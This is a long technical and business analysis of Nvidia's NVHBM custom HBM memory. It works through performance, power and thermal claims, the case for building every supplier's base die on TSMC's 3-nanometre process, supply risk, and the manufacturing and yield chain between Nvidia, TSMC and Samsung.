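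Samsung has made a more modest claim for the same change. Financial News (2026), a South Korean newspaper, reports that Samsung puts the memory controller at about 5% to 10% of a GPU's area and expects moving it to improve performance by 10% to 20%. The area figure seems high for the controller alone, since eight times the 1.8 square millimetres in Yogananda and Li's model is about 14 square millimetres, less than 2% of a large GPU die of 800 square millimetres. Samsung is probably counting the PHY or other surrounding circuits too.

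The claim of 30% more end-to-end performance is the hardest to assess. Nvidia names no model, workload or number of users, and does not say whether it measured or simulated the gain. It attributes the figure to the combined effect of more bandwidth, more area and less power. Suppose a program spends a share f of its time waiting for memory and the rest on arithmetic, and that the XPU turns 25% more area into 25% more arithmetic speed. Then

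speed-up = 1 ÷ (f ÷ 1.30 + (1 − f) ÷ 1.25)

The result is 1.25 for a program that only does arithmetic, 1.27 for an even split and 1.30 for one that only waits for memory. On these assumptions, a program gains 30% only if it is limited entirely by memory bandwidth, in which case the extra area contributes nothing. The 25% figure is also optimistic, because the additional arithmetic circuits need power. Nvidia's 30% therefore looks like a best case for memory-limited work rather than an average.

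### Working through the power claim

The developer post equates the 15% power saving with up to 15,000 more XPUs (accelerators) of 2,000 watts each in a 1-gigawatt data centre. If the whole gigawatt goes to XPUs, the site can run 1,000,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = 500,000 of them. Running 515,000 would require each to use no more than about 1,942 watts, a saving of 58 watts. If that saving is 15% of the memory's power, HBM uses about 390 watts per XPU, nearly a fifth of the XPU's 2,000 watts.

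Cooling, power conversion, ordinary processors and network equipment also use part of a real site's power supply. Suppose, for illustration, that they add a fixed 800 watts per XPU. The site then holds about 357,000 XPUs, and saving 58 watts on each makes room for roughly 7,600 more, about half of Nvidia's figure. Any such overhead reduces the gain.

Whether NVHBM can save 58 watts depends mainly on the energy its link uses per bit. With eight stacks per XPU, HBM would draw about 49 watts per stack, and NVHBM would save 7.3 watts of that. Yogananda and Li put the wide interface's energy use at 0.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit of useful data, counting both ends, or about 22 watts at HBM4E's 3 terabytes per second. Tom's Hardware reports 9 watts for an HBM4E PHY, so two similar ends would use 18 watts, reasonably close to the 22-watt figure.

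Saving 7.3 of those 22 watts would mean using about 0.6 picojoules per useful bit. In the simulation, the addresses and headers for a 32-byte read take up another 32 bytes, so the link moves two bits for each useful one. It can use no more than about 0.3 picojoules per bit it moves.

Published links fall on both sides of that threshold. Yogananda and Li cite a 3-nanometre link that measured 0.6 picojoules per bit. At that level, the narrow interface would use a third more energy than the wide one it replaced. The target for UCIe, an industry standard for connections between chips, is 0.3. A 5-nanometre test chip, whose designers included Nvidia's William Dally, reached 0.19. Nvidia's claim is therefore achievable, and the company has relevant experience, but a narrow link does not necessarily save power.

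The power and bandwidth gains may not both apply at once. A stack that moved 30% more data on 15% less power would use 35% less energy per bit. That would be hard to achieve through the link alone, because a large part of HBM's energy goes to reading the DRAM cells and moving data through the stack, which the link does not reduce. More likely, Nvidia measured the two figures at different speeds, or part of the improvement comes from comparing a new base die with an older one. Tom's Hardware expects some standard HBM4E to be able to reuse HBM4 base dies, which would make the second explanation plausible.

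### Heat under the DRAM

The extra space is a minor drawback of the move. Yogananda and Li's complete controller and link add about 7 square millimetres to the base die, before subtracting the area of the old PHY. SK Hynix's HBM4 measures 12.8 by 11 millimetres, according to ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the addition would take up around 5% of its roughly 141 square millimetres. Samsung also considers most of a standard base die to be passive routing, which leaves room for more circuits.

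Removing the heat is harder. The heat sink sits above the stack, so much of the heat from the base die has to pass through the core dies, which resist its flow. The DRAM also tolerates heat poorly, because its capacitors leak faster when they are warm. Above 85 °C the memory has to refresh twice as often, and *A3D-MoE* (2025), a paper on stacking memory and logic together, uses 95 °C as the upper limit for the DRAM dies. Heat also reaches the memory from the neighbouring processor and through the package, so its temperature cannot be predicted from its own power alone, according to *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026).

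In Yogananda and Li's thermal estimate, a busy stack of sixteen core dies starts at 85 °C. The controller in the base die adds only about half a watt, equivalent to roughly 1 °C. The link matters far more:

| Link energy, picojoules per bit | Change in base-die power | Hottest DRAM temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | +1.94 watts | 89.5 °C |
| 0.4 | About zero | 85 °C |
| 0.3 | −0.96 watts | 82.8 °C |

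If Nvidia's power claim is right, the link probably uses 0.3 picojoules or less, and the whole base die should run cooler than a standard one. However, the estimate is for HBM4 at 8 gigabits per second and assumes that the DRAM's power stays the same. A stack with 30% more bandwidth than HBM4E would be hotter to begin with.

Even if total power falls, a smaller PHY can still create a hot spot because it concentrates its power in less area. Samsung expects power density to rise from 0.5 watts per square millimetre in standard HBM4E to more than 2 in standard HBM5, as connection speeds roughly double. It proposes a "heat path block" to carry heat away, and says that one covering more than half of the PHY would lower the peak temperature by more than 35%. ServeTheHome reports that Samsung describes the thermal effect of moving the controller as manageable.

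SK Hynix also locates the heat problem around the PHY. Its i-HBM design places a heat-conducting, electrically insulating material there and aims to reduce thermal resistance by more than 30%. The Korea Times (2026) reports that SK Hynix plans to use i-HBM from HBM5 onwards. NVHBM reportedly builds on HBM4E, so its first version would not include i-HBM unless SK Hynix changes that plan.

Jeong and colleagues warn that too much heat from the base die can flip bits in the DRAM above, and conclude that only low-power circuits belong there. They propose adding circuits that expand compressed model weights as they leave the memory. In a 12-nanometre process, these would draw 11.4 watts per stack, many times more than the controller draws in Yogananda and Li's model. After scaling the power down to represent a more advanced process, they found that a base die with the controllers, the link and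 these circuits stayed within its thermal limit. Their result supports Samsung's view of the controller. However, both companies want to sell custom HBM, and neither has published temperatures from a finished NVHBM stack.

### Custom HBM before NVHBM

Weng's DIGITIMES article *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (2026) describes NVHBM as an extension of existing custom HBM, in which Nvidia manages the design and pairs the relocated controller with its own PHY and link. This is plainly right about the engineering. Yogananda and Li trace the basic arrangement to the Hybrid Memory Cube, a stacked memory presented in 2011 with controllers in its bottom layer and a packet-based serial link to the processor.

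Marvell's design is the closest recent precedent. Marvell (2024) announced a custom HBM architecture that uses a fast serial link and moves supporting logic into the base die, and was already working on it with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. It claimed the design uses up to 25% less silicon area and up to 70% less interface power, and makes room for up to 33% more stacks. Counterpoint Research judges that Marvell specified the same architecture as NVHBM, and in more detail.

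Marvell's claimed 70% power reduction applies only to the interface, while Nvidia's 15% applies to HBM as a whole. On the estimates above, the interface uses about 22 of a stack's 49 watts, so Marvell's reduction would lower HBM power by nearly a third. Nvidia's claim is still the more cautious one. A narrower interface also frees some of the processor's edge, but the extra stacks Marvell promises would still need space around the processor, because each stack stays the same size.

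Memory makers and TSMC had been developing similar products. In February 2026, Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Accelerates Preparation of Next-Generation Products Including cHBM and zHBM* quoted a Samsung executive saying that custom HBM with a direct chip-to-chip link had reduced power consumption by more than half in experiments. He did not specify whether the reduction applied to the interface or the whole stack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs*, Micron was developing HBM4E with multiple customers, whose base dies could be configured differently.

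TSMC's version resembles NVHBM most closely in manufacturing. At its European forum in November 2025, nine months before Nvidia's announcement, TSMC described a custom HBM4E base die on its N3P process with room for the memory controller and a custom link. Tom's Hardware also describes an easier form of customisation, in which the base die keeps the standard interface and gains extra logic or a cache, so a processor built for ordinary HBM4E could still use the stack.

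NVHBM gives up that compatibility. A stack with Nvidia's link cannot work with a processor designed for the JEDEC interface, and an XPU built for NVHBM cannot use standard HBM without a redesign. For a memory maker, the risk is mostly in the base die. Samsung says its custom HBM can use the same core dies as its standard products, so it could redirect unused core dies to other customers if an order shrank. Finished stacks and spare base dies would have no buyers outside Nvidia's programme.

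XPU designers face the opposite risk, because they would have no standard memory to fall back on if NVHBM ran short. Nvidia addresses this by offering the same implementation through several memory makers. Marvell was also working with all three memory makers, but Counterpoint Research says it lacked Nvidia's named customer, Amazon's chip-design unit Annapurna Labs, and Nvidia's standard rack system for the finished accelerators.

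## Why Nvidia wants all suppliers on one process

According to the Seoul Economic Daily's October report, the three memory makers build their base dies in different ways. As 張 relays the report, these differences make it hard to guarantee that one design will perform consistently across suppliers, and Nvidia has to validate each supplier's version separately. A common process would ease both problems. 黃 gives the same reasons and adds that a common process would make data transfer more efficient, but does not explain how.

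In August, Nvidia made a similar case for NVHBM as a whole, saying that a standard implementation available from several memory makers would reduce the work of integrating and qualifying each one's memory. In its developer post, Nvidia describes qualification as a possible bottleneck for custom accelerators and offers base dies already validated with memory makers.

Neither post names TSMC, any other foundry or a process node. Five days after the announcement, Counterpoint Research expected the memory makers to make the base die themselves, to Nvidia's design. The newspaper's sources are therefore the only basis for the claim that suppliers must use TSMC.

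The newspaper reports that Nvidia is spared the work, while Nvidia says the companies designing XPUs are. Both can be true, because Nvidia would check the base dies first and XPU designers would then test the finished stacks with their own chips.

### From circuit description to finished layout

An engineer first writes a memory controller as code that specifies what the circuit does in each clock cycle. This code is largely independent of the factory that will make the chip. Software then translates it into a network of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates and one-bit stores. Each foundry has a separate cell library for each process, listing the size, speed and power of every cell.

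Other software places the cells and draws the wires between them. It has to follow the foundry's design rules, which set limits such as the narrowest wire and the smallest gap between two wires. The foundry uses the resulting physical layout to make the masks that pattern the wafer.

A company that moves the controller to another foundry can keep the code but has to redo most of the later work. The new foundry's cells have different sizes and speeds, and its wires have different electrical resistance, so signals arrive at different times.

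Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller runs at 2 gigahertz, so each signal has 500 picoseconds to reach its destination. One signal passes through 20 cells. If each cell takes 22 picoseconds, including its wire, the signal arrives after 440 picoseconds and the circuit works. On another foundry's process, where each cell takes 26 picoseconds, the same signal arrives after 520 picoseconds, which is too late.

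The engineers could fix this with larger, faster cells, which use more power and area. They could also split the path over two clock cycles, which delays requests slightly, or slow the clock to about 1.9 gigahertz. Each fix gives a controller that does the same job with different speed, power or area, which is the kind of unevenness the newspaper describes.

The PHY is harder to move to another process than the controller. Much of it is analogue circuitry, which engineers tune to the transistors of one process, and software can automate less of this work than it can for the controller. In Yogananda and Li's simulated link, each bit lasts only 31 picoseconds, so small timing errors matter. Engineers usually measure such a circuit on a test chip before using it in a product. The foundry takes months to make a test chip, and a bad result means making another.

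### Differences that a common process leaves

The three suppliers already use three different base-die processes for HBM4. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Seeks to Raise HBM4 Specs in Response to AMD Competition* (2025) describes the base die as decisive in reaching higher speeds. According to the version carried by the trade site I-Connect007, if Nvidia's demand for faster HBM4 left it with too little supply or raised power use and costs too far, it could drop the demand, sort its products into tiers that use different suppliers' memory, or give slower suppliers more time to pass certification. TrendForce expected these choices to affect how quickly Nvidia could increase production of its Vera Rubin systems.

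The case for one process is that Nvidia wants every supplier to use Nvidia's controller and link, and a finished layout can be copied only within the same process. Memory does not need a common process to be interchangeable, since all three makers sell HBM4 that follows one JEDEC standard. Nvidia could instead publish a specification for its link and let each maker design circuits to meet it.

Even then, the stacks would not be identical. Each maker has its own manufacturing recipe for 1c DRAM, so the core dies will still differ in timing and power. The makers also bond their stacks differently.

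The base dies may also differ. The JEDEC standard lets each maker arrange the connections between its base die and its core dies. Nvidia may therefore need three base dies with the same controller and link but different TSV areas. It has not disclosed whether it plans one layout or several.

### Counting the qualification work

The table compares three suppliers on three processes with three suppliers on one. It is a simplified illustration, since Nvidia has not published its qualification plan.

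| Work | Three processes | One process |
|---|---|---|
| Layout of the controller and link | 3 times | Once |
| Test chips for that layout | 3 sets | 1 set |
| Fitting the layout to each maker's core dies | 3 times | 3 times |
| Qualification of complete stacks | 3 suppliers | 3 suppliers |

Let D be the cost of laying out and testing the controller and link on one process, and Q the cost of the work that Nvidia and its partners must repeat for every supplier. Then

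three processes = 3D + 3Q

one process = D + 3Q

The saving is 2D. If D and Q are equal, the total falls by a third. If D is half of Q, it falls by 22%, and if D is twice Q, by 44%. The saving cannot reach two-thirds of the total, however expensive the layout is, because three suppliers still have to qualify their stacks.

A common process should also make each remaining qualification easier. If one maker's stack fails a test that the other two pass, engineers can check the core dies and bonding first, because all three stacks use the same controller and link.

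The XPU contains the other end of the link, which needs a layout in the XPU's own process. Standardising the base die lets an XPU designer test against one design at the memory end instead of three, but the designer still has to create the XPU layout if no ready-made version exists for its process.

Samsung's HBM4 gives an idea of how long qualification can take. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans 2027 HBM Logic Die Design* (2025) cites an August 2025 Seoul Economic Daily report that Samsung had delivered samples to Nvidia in July, that they had passed the initial tests, and that mass production could begin as early as November or December. Samsung began mass production in February 2026, about seven months after delivering the samples. The later start may have had several causes, but an extra round of base-die testing could easily add months to such a schedule.

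Delays of this kind can change Nvidia's own products. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported in August that short DRAM supply and uncertainty over when suppliers' HBM4E would pass validation had led Nvidia to reconsider the memory for its planned Rubin Ultra GPU. The original design used HBM4E stacks with 12 core dies, but Nvidia was also evaluating HBM4E stacks with 8 and HBM4 stacks with 8 or 12. Rubin Ultra uses standard memory, but its case shows why Nvidia would want fewer versions to validate.

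### The choice of 3 nanometres

Nvidia's wish for a common process explains why it would choose one node, but not why it would choose 3 nanometres. 黃 mentions better HBM performance as the general aim, and neither 張 nor Reuters compares 3 nanometres with the alternatives.

In August 2025, long before NVHBM had a name, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that Nvidia was developing its own 3-nanometre base die and that small-scale trial production was planned for the second half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Eyes Small-Scale HBM Base Die Production in 2027* (2025). TrendForce itself expected Nvidia to start with standard HBM4E from SK Hynix, on a 12-nanometre base die, in the first half of 2027. It expected custom HBM4E on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, also from SK Hynix, to follow from the second half of 2027 through 2028.

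If those reports were right, Nvidia had chosen the node at least 14 months before the news about Samsung. It may have planned the design around SK Hynix and TSMC, then asked the other suppliers to match it. This is an inference, but it would explain why Samsung had to accept a rival's process instead of proposing its own.

Sources give several technical reasons for using an advanced node. The Commercial Times said that connections faster than 10 gigabits per second need a base die made on a process of 12 nanometres or smaller. This rules out older DRAM processes but does not require 3 nanometres, since Samsung's 4-nanometre base die reaches 13 gigabits per second. NVHBM's link probably runs its wires even faster, but a 5-nanometre test chip that William Dally helped design showed that an efficient link does not need 3 nanometres either.

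In a commentary in the Taiwanese press, *NVIDIA輝達NVHBM系列 2*, 陳 (2026) argues that only 5- or 3-nanometre transistors are dense enough to fit the controller into the base die. This is doubtful, because even at three times their size in Yogananda and Li's model, the controller and link would take up only about 15% of the base die.

How much a die expands when it heats up depends largely on the silicon, which is the same material at 12 nanometres as at 3. This casts doubt on another of 陳's claims, that a base die would expand at the same rate as the processor if both were made on the same advanced process.

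Lower power is a better reason because it would keep the DRAM cooler, but halving the controller's power would lower the DRAM's temperature by only about half a degree in Yogananda and Li's model. Density and power would matter more if Nvidia added more circuits to the base die. TrendForce expected Nvidia to do so, and described custom base dies that take over some of the GPU's functions.

The most convincing reason is probably that Nvidia can reuse existing work, although no source gives this reason. TSMC makes Nvidia's Rubin GPU on a 3-nanometre process, so Nvidia's engineers already know the cell libraries and have working circuits for that family of processes. TSMC had also planned to use N3P for its own custom HBM4E base die. With a 4- or 12-nanometre process, Nvidia would have to redo some of this work, and the chip would be slower or less efficient, though probably cheaper.

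Nvidia also has a commercial reason to choose TSMC over Samsung's foundry. SK Hynix already buys base dies from TSMC and Micron plans to, and TSMC doesn't sell memory. If Nvidia chose Samsung's foundry, SK Hynix and Micron would depend on a direct competitor for part of their product. Samsung's own plans also do not include a 3-nanometre base die. In March 2026 its head of memory development described a move from 4 nanometres in HBM4 to 2 nanometres in HBM5, according to Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway*.

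### Bargaining with the memory makers

Custom HBM normally weakens the buyer's position, because a company that has designed a processor around one memory maker's base die cannot easily switch to another if the price rises or deliveries slip. A standard implementation would let Nvidia customise the memory and still choose between suppliers. The memory makers would compete on their core dies, stacking and price, and none could charge more for a better base die.

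In August 2025, unnamed industry sources described Nvidia's plan to design its own logic die as an attempt to curb the negotiating power of SK Hynix and TSMC and control costs, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed by TrendForce. Nvidia has not stated these aims, but a large buyer would be expected to have them. Designing the die would give Nvidia more say over specifications and over which suppliers it used.

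How much Nvidia could save is less clear, because prices also depend on how much memory is available. TrendForce's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* (2025) reports that Nvidia opened talks with the three makers in May 2025 about HBM3E for the following year. Buyers had more bargaining power then, and early prices came out well below the previous year's. Later, larger orders for AI processors and a general DRAM shortage pushed prices up again. HBM3E followed the same JEDEC standard throughout, which made suppliers interchangeable, but this did not protect buyers from higher prices once memory was short.

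TrendForce expects DRAM supply to remain tight through 2027, and Samsung says it has already sold that year's HBM at its target prices. A common base die is therefore unlikely to make memory much cheaper for Nvidia in the near term. It would help Nvidia more in securing supply, because Nvidia could accept stacks from whichever maker qualified first and direct later orders to whichever had capacity.

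### Nvidia's hold on XPU designers

To switch an XPU from NVHBM back to standard HBM, its designer would need a new PHY, a controller and a different interposer layout. In practice that means waiting for the next generation of the chip.

TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* points out that Nvidia also controls access through NVLink Fusion's list of partners. Weng thinks Nvidia is extending its competitive advantage from GPUs to the memory architecture of custom chips, and trying to define how those chips connect to memory and to each other. Counterpoint Research says Nvidia can now earn revenue by selling the network, rack, system design, software and memory subsystem for an accelerator that another company designs.

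The programme is gaining ways to reach customers. Five days after the NVHBM announcement, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion and agreed to offer it to its XPU customers. Counterpoint Research says the deal came with $3.5 billion from Nvidia. Marvell has also joined NVLink Fusion, which Counterpoint Research says leaves Broadcom as the only large design house without a tie to Nvidia.

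Commitment to NVHBM is small so far, with Amazon's Annapurna Labs the only named customer. Counterpoint Research says adoption will begin with Amazon's Trainium4 accelerator, but TechRadar points out that Nvidia's announcement links Trainium4 to NVLink Fusion and does not specify which chip will use NVHBM. The Commercial Times expected only a limited effect on companies that design custom chips, because cloud providers had invested in such chips to depend less on Nvidia.

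Those providers have another reason to hesitate, because XPUs could compete with Nvidia's future GPUs for the same stacks. Nvidia has not explained how supply would be divided in a shortage.

In return, NVHBM would give XPU designers a ready-made controller and base dies that the memory makers have already validated. That could shorten the design of a new accelerator considerably, and small design teams would benefit most. Without NVHBM, a company that wanted its own custom HBM from three makers would have to work with each of them on a base die, or settle for one supplier.

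NVHBM compares less favourably with ordinary HBM4E, which also comes from three makers and leaves the XPU designer in control of the memory controller. Because NVHBM adds no new suppliers, the case for choosing it over HBM4E depends on its promised improvements in bandwidth, power and area.

### Three suppliers and one foundry

Nvidia's developer post lists "supply resiliency" among NVHBM's benefits. Yet if the October report is right, all three suppliers would depend on TSMC for the same component. HBM4 base dies, by contrast, come from three manufacturers, so a problem at one leaves the other two unaffected.

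Suppose each manufacturer has an independent 10% chance of a serious interruption in a given year. The chance of losing every manufacturer in the same year is 0.1% if there are three and 10% if there is only one. The average loss of supply is the same in both cases, but a buyer can cope with losing one supplier far more easily than with losing all three.

South Korean concern about this predates NVHBM. Asia Business Daily's *TSMC Holding the Fate of Samsung and SK HBM Simultaneously* raised it when TSMC was preparing to make base dies for HBM4.

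The added risk is smaller than the example suggests, because TSMC already makes most leading AI processors and joins many of them to their memory. If an earthquake or a blockade stopped its factories, a base die made by Samsung would be of little use without a processor to connect to. Sharing one process adds more risk from narrower problems, such as a shortage of 3-nanometre capacity or low yield on the base die. A fault in Nvidia's shared layout could also affect all three suppliers, even if TSMC made the dies perfectly.

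Dependence on TSMC for memory would matter more if XPU designers moved their processors to another manufacturer. Amazon and Google are reportedly considering Samsung as a contract manufacturer because TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity is short (Lee, 2026, *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*). An Amazon accelerator made by Samsung would still need TSMC if it used NVHBM.

Samsung's own foundry could provide a second source, but not at short notice. The base die would need a new layout, test chips and another qualification, whether the foundry used 2 nanometres, as 黃 reports, or another node. Samsung and Nvidia would have to start that work well before a shortage, and they would end up with two versions of a product that is meant to be uniform.

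Relying on TSMC also reduces Nvidia's bargaining power. The Korea Economic Daily reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to diversify its sources of logic dies, partly to reduce TSMC's influence, but the reported request would concentrate production at TSMC. A second foundry would help Nvidia negotiate lower prices, so its apparent willingness to give that up suggests that it does want to avoid repeated design and qualification work.

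## How the work would pass between Nvidia, TSMC and Samsung

Under a plan not yet carried out, Nvidia would write the circuit code for an NVHBM base die, TSMC would manufacture the die, and Samsung would stack memory on it. The stack would then probably go back to TSMC, which would mount it beside a processor.

The Seoul Economic Daily reports only two of the steps, the base dies from TSMC and the 1c core dies. Nvidia has described its own part of the design. The rest of the table is inferred from how memory makers normally build HBM with an outside foundry.

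| Step | What enters | What leaves | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and link design | Needs of XPU designers and memory makers | Circuit code and link design | Nvidia | Stated by Nvidia |
| Base-die layout | Nvidia's circuits, TSMC's design rules, positions of Samsung's TSVs | Layout file | Nvidia, Samsung or a design firm | Unknown |
| Wafer production | Layout file, blank wafers | Base wafers | TSMC | Newspaper report |
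| Preparation and wafer test | Base wafers | Thinned wafers, map of good dies | TSMC, Samsung or both | Inferred |
| DRAM production | Blank wafers | Tested 1c core dies | Samsung | Newspaper report |
| Stacking and bonding | Base wafers, core dies | Stacks | Samsung | Inferred |
| Stack test | Stacks | Stacks that pass | Samsung, to limits agreed with Nvidia | Inferred |
| Mounting | Stacks, processor, interposer | Finished accelerator | Probably TSMC | Inferred |

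### From circuit code to base wafer

Nvidia supplies the controller and the custom PHY, but its developer post describes the base die as "designed and validated with leading memory vendors", so Samsung should have some part in the design. That part is most likely the TSV area, which has to match Samsung's core dies.

Someone then has to combine Nvidia's circuits, the TSV area and the test circuits into one layout. Nvidia could do this itself, as it does for its GPUs, or hire a design firm. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Secures Another AI Opportunity, Winning Order from SK Hynix* (2024) relayed a Taiwanese report that TSMC's affiliate GUC was working on the HBM4 base die for SK Hynix, though none of the three companies confirmed the order.

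GUC's schedule for a standard HBM4 PHY is a rough guide to how long the next stage takes. GUC sent the layout to TSMC in March 2025, for the N3P process, and expected to validate the circuit with real memory in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about ten to twelve months for one block, although some of that time may have been spent waiting for memory samples. A complete base die with a new controller is unlikely to be quicker.

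TSMC then builds the transistors on the wafer, followed by the wiring. Foundries usually etch and fill the TSVs between those two stages, so TSMC would probably make them too. The wafer leaves the production line at full thickness, with the lower ends of the TSVs still buried in silicon.

### Preparing the two kinds of wafer

A manufacturer exposes the buried ends by attaching the wafer to a temporary carrier and grinding away its back. It also adds bumps, the tiny metal contacts that join one die to the next. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes these steps for DRAM wafers, and a base wafer needs much the same treatment. Both TSMC and Samsung have the equipment. 陳 writes that TSMC delivers base wafers to SK Hynix for stacking, but does not specify who thins them. The commentary is a weak source, though this part of it matches normal practice.

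Before stacking, a tester touches each base die with fine probes and records which ones work. This check is less complete for NVHBM than for a simple base die, because the tester can run the controller only against simulated memory. A timing fault between the controller and a real core die may appear only after stacking.

Samsung makes the core dies separately. The top die of the stack needs no TSVs, has bumps on only one side, and is thicker than the others to withstand later handling. In *HBM Base Die, Explained*, Sean (2026) relays Micron's description of the same approach for HBM4, with separate wafers for the core dies, the top die and the base die. Micron stacks only dies that have passed their tests, and Samsung almost certainly does too.

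A DRAM wafer takes months to make, so Samsung would have to start the core dies well before the base wafers arrived. A delay at TSMC would leave Samsung with finished DRAM it could not yet use.

### Stacking, testing and mounting

Samsung builds its stacks upwards from the base die. According to Patel and colleagues, it puts a non-conductive film between the layers and bonds each layer separately with heat and pressure. The TSVs are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the bonding machine must place each die to within a few micrometres, and sometimes to within one. Samsung has also promoted hybrid bonding, which joins the dies without bumps, but has not disclosed which technique it would use for NVHBM.

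The finished stack goes through another test, at full speed and high temperature. With standard HBM, the tester connects to the JEDEC interface and sends commands to the DRAM directly. On an NVHBM stack, it can reach the DRAM only through Nvidia's link and controller. Samsung would need either a tester built for that link or a test mode that bypasses the controller, and would depend on Nvidia for either.

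Stacks that pass testing go to the company that assembles the accelerator. 陳 describes SK Hynix's stacks going back to TSMC for assembly, and Samsung's would probably go there too, because TSMC makes most leading AI processors. Even the tests after assembly miss some faults. Patel and colleagues report that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in data centres.

### How the losses multiply

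All the figures in this example are assumed. If 80% of TSMC's base dies pass the wafer test, Samsung needs 1,250 dies to start 1,000 stacks, and the 250 rejects waste no DRAM.

The more expensive faults are those that the wafer tests miss. Suppose that 98% of the base dies that passed really are good, that the same is true of 99.5% of the core dies, and that each bond succeeds 99% of the time. For a stack of 12 core dies, which needs 12 bonds,

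stack yield = 0.98 × 0.995¹² × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.82

Of 1,000 stacks, about 818 work. Bonding accounts for most of the loss, since a 99% yield per layer falls to 89% over 12 layers (0.99¹²). (Patel and colleagues also use 99% as an illustration but give 87% for 12 layers, which seems to be a mistake.) With 16 core dies, about 770 stacks work. Real stacks can have lower yields as they get taller, because small misalignments harmless in one layer add up over many.

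Faulty base dies spoil 20 of the 1,000 stacks. Those 20 contain 240 core dies, nearly all of them good, and Samsung cannot take a bonded stack apart to reuse them. If 10% of the base dies that passed the wafer test were faulty, 100 stacks containing 1,200 core dies would fail for this reason, and total output would fall to about 751 stacks.

The loss from a faulty base die is much larger than the price of the die. If a base die cost $40, each of the 12 core dies $20, and stacking and testing $60, the whole stack would cost $340. A refund from TSMC for the base die would cover only about 12% of that.

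A fault found after mounting is even worse, because one bad stack can waste the processor and the good stacks mounted with it. If 99.5% of the stacks that passed their final test still work once mounted, an accelerator with eight stacks has a 4% chance of a memory fault.

Makers can still use some dies with defects, because DRAM has spare rows of cells and designers can include spare TSVs.

### Responsibility for a failed stack

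When a base die fails inside a stack, any of the three companies could be at fault. Nvidia may have made a design error, which every base die would share. TSMC may have produced a defect that the wafer test missed. Samsung may have cracked a good die while bonding it, since pressing the layers together can damage bumps.

A foundry usually charges by the wafer and guarantees that its transistors and wires meet agreed electrical limits. It does not guarantee that the customer's design works, or pay for other companies' chips that the customer later attaches. Unless the companies agreed otherwise, Samsung would bear most of the cost of a stack spoiled by a bad base die.

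The strictness of the wafer test is likely to be a major point of negotiation. A stricter test means Samsung wastes less DRAM on faulty base dies, but it also rejects more dies, including some that would have worked. Whoever pays for the rejected dies will want a looser test than whoever pays for the wasted DRAM.

Some stacks also have more than one fault. In the example above, about 3 of the 20 stacks with a bad base die would have failed anyway because of a bad core die or bond. A contract could split the cost of those stacks or assign it by a fixed rule. Either would be cheaper than investigating each stack.

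### Samsung's usual route

According to TrendForce, Samsung makes every part of its HBM4, including the base die, and packages it in-house. Kwon calls this one-stop production a traditional strength of the company.

A bad base die wastes just as much DRAM on this route, but the whole loss stays inside Samsung. The memory and foundry divisions may argue over whose budget should cover it, but they can settle that without a contract with an outside company. Their engineers can compare a failed stack with the foundry's production records and change the base die and core dies together. With NVHBM, a change to the base die would need Nvidia's agreement and new masks at TSMC, and could also affect SK Hynix and Micron.

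But making everything in one company does not guarantee good results. Patel and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that Samsung's HBM yields were worse than those of SK Hynix and Micron. This was before Samsung's HBM4 reached mass production, so it is weak evidence about the 4-nanometre base die, but it does suggest that Samsung's difficulties came partly from making and stacking the DRAM, which Samsung would still do itself for NVHBM.

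The route would also be longer than for Samsung's standard stacks, which need only the trip from South Korea to Taiwan. TSMC's 3-nanometre production is concentrated in Taiwan and Samsung's HBM packaging in South Korea, so the base wafers would first travel to South Korea, and the finished stacks would probably travel back to Taiwan.

### Confidentiality between two rivals

TSMC gives its customers a design kit for each process, under confidentiality agreements. The kit contains the design rules and detailed models of how the transistors and wires behave. TSMC would not want engineers in Samsung's foundry division to see the 3-nanometre kit.

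How much Samsung has to see depends on who does the layout. If Nvidia or a design firm does it, Samsung's memory engineers can work from a much shorter specification that gives the contact positions, the die's thickness, and the heat and pressure it can withstand. If Samsung lays out the TSV area itself, its engineers need at least some of the design rules.

The usual safeguard is to give access only to named staff, on isolated computers, and to keep those people off competing work for a fixed period. For Samsung, this would mean keeping the memory staff who work on NVHBM separate from the foundry division. Reuters, 張 and 黃 do not mention any such arrangement.

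Samsung's reported fallback would make this barrier harder to maintain. If Samsung's own foundry had to make NVHBM base dies, its engineers would want to know which problems had come up at TSMC and how the companies had solved them. Samsung's memory staff would know, but might not be allowed to tell them. It would be safer for Nvidia to give its circuit code directly to Samsung's foundry, whose engineers could then create a new layout without TSMC's information.

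Samsung also has secrets to protect. Patel and colleagues describe the TSV layout as proprietary and as one of the main differences between memory makers. SK Hynix, for example, rearranged the power TSVs in its HBM3E and ended up with almost six times as many TSVs, which cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75%. Samsung would have to reveal part of its layout to whoever designs the base die. TSMC, which also makes base dies for SK Hynix, would receive it too, in the file for the masks.

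Samsung and TSMC have exchanged technical information before. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build base dies for HBM4 memory* (2024), a TSMC director says the company was working with Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix on integrating HBM4. Samsung also worked with TSMC to ensure its stacks were compatible with CoWoS. Compatibility depends mainly on a finished stack's size and electrical behaviour, which are less commercially sensitive than its internal design.

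The companies would have to share much more information to find the cause of a fault. Suppose a batch of NVHBM stacks fails at high temperature. Samsung could bond core dies from the same batch to base dies from a different TSMC wafer. If the new stacks work, the original base wafer is the likely cause. If they also fail, the fault is more likely to be in the core dies or the bonding. If only certain combinations fail, the controller's timing may be too tight for some of Samsung's DRAM, even though every die meets its own specification. To narrow down the cause further, engineers would need TSMC's production records, Samsung's bonding and DRAM data, and Nvidia's knowledge of the controller.

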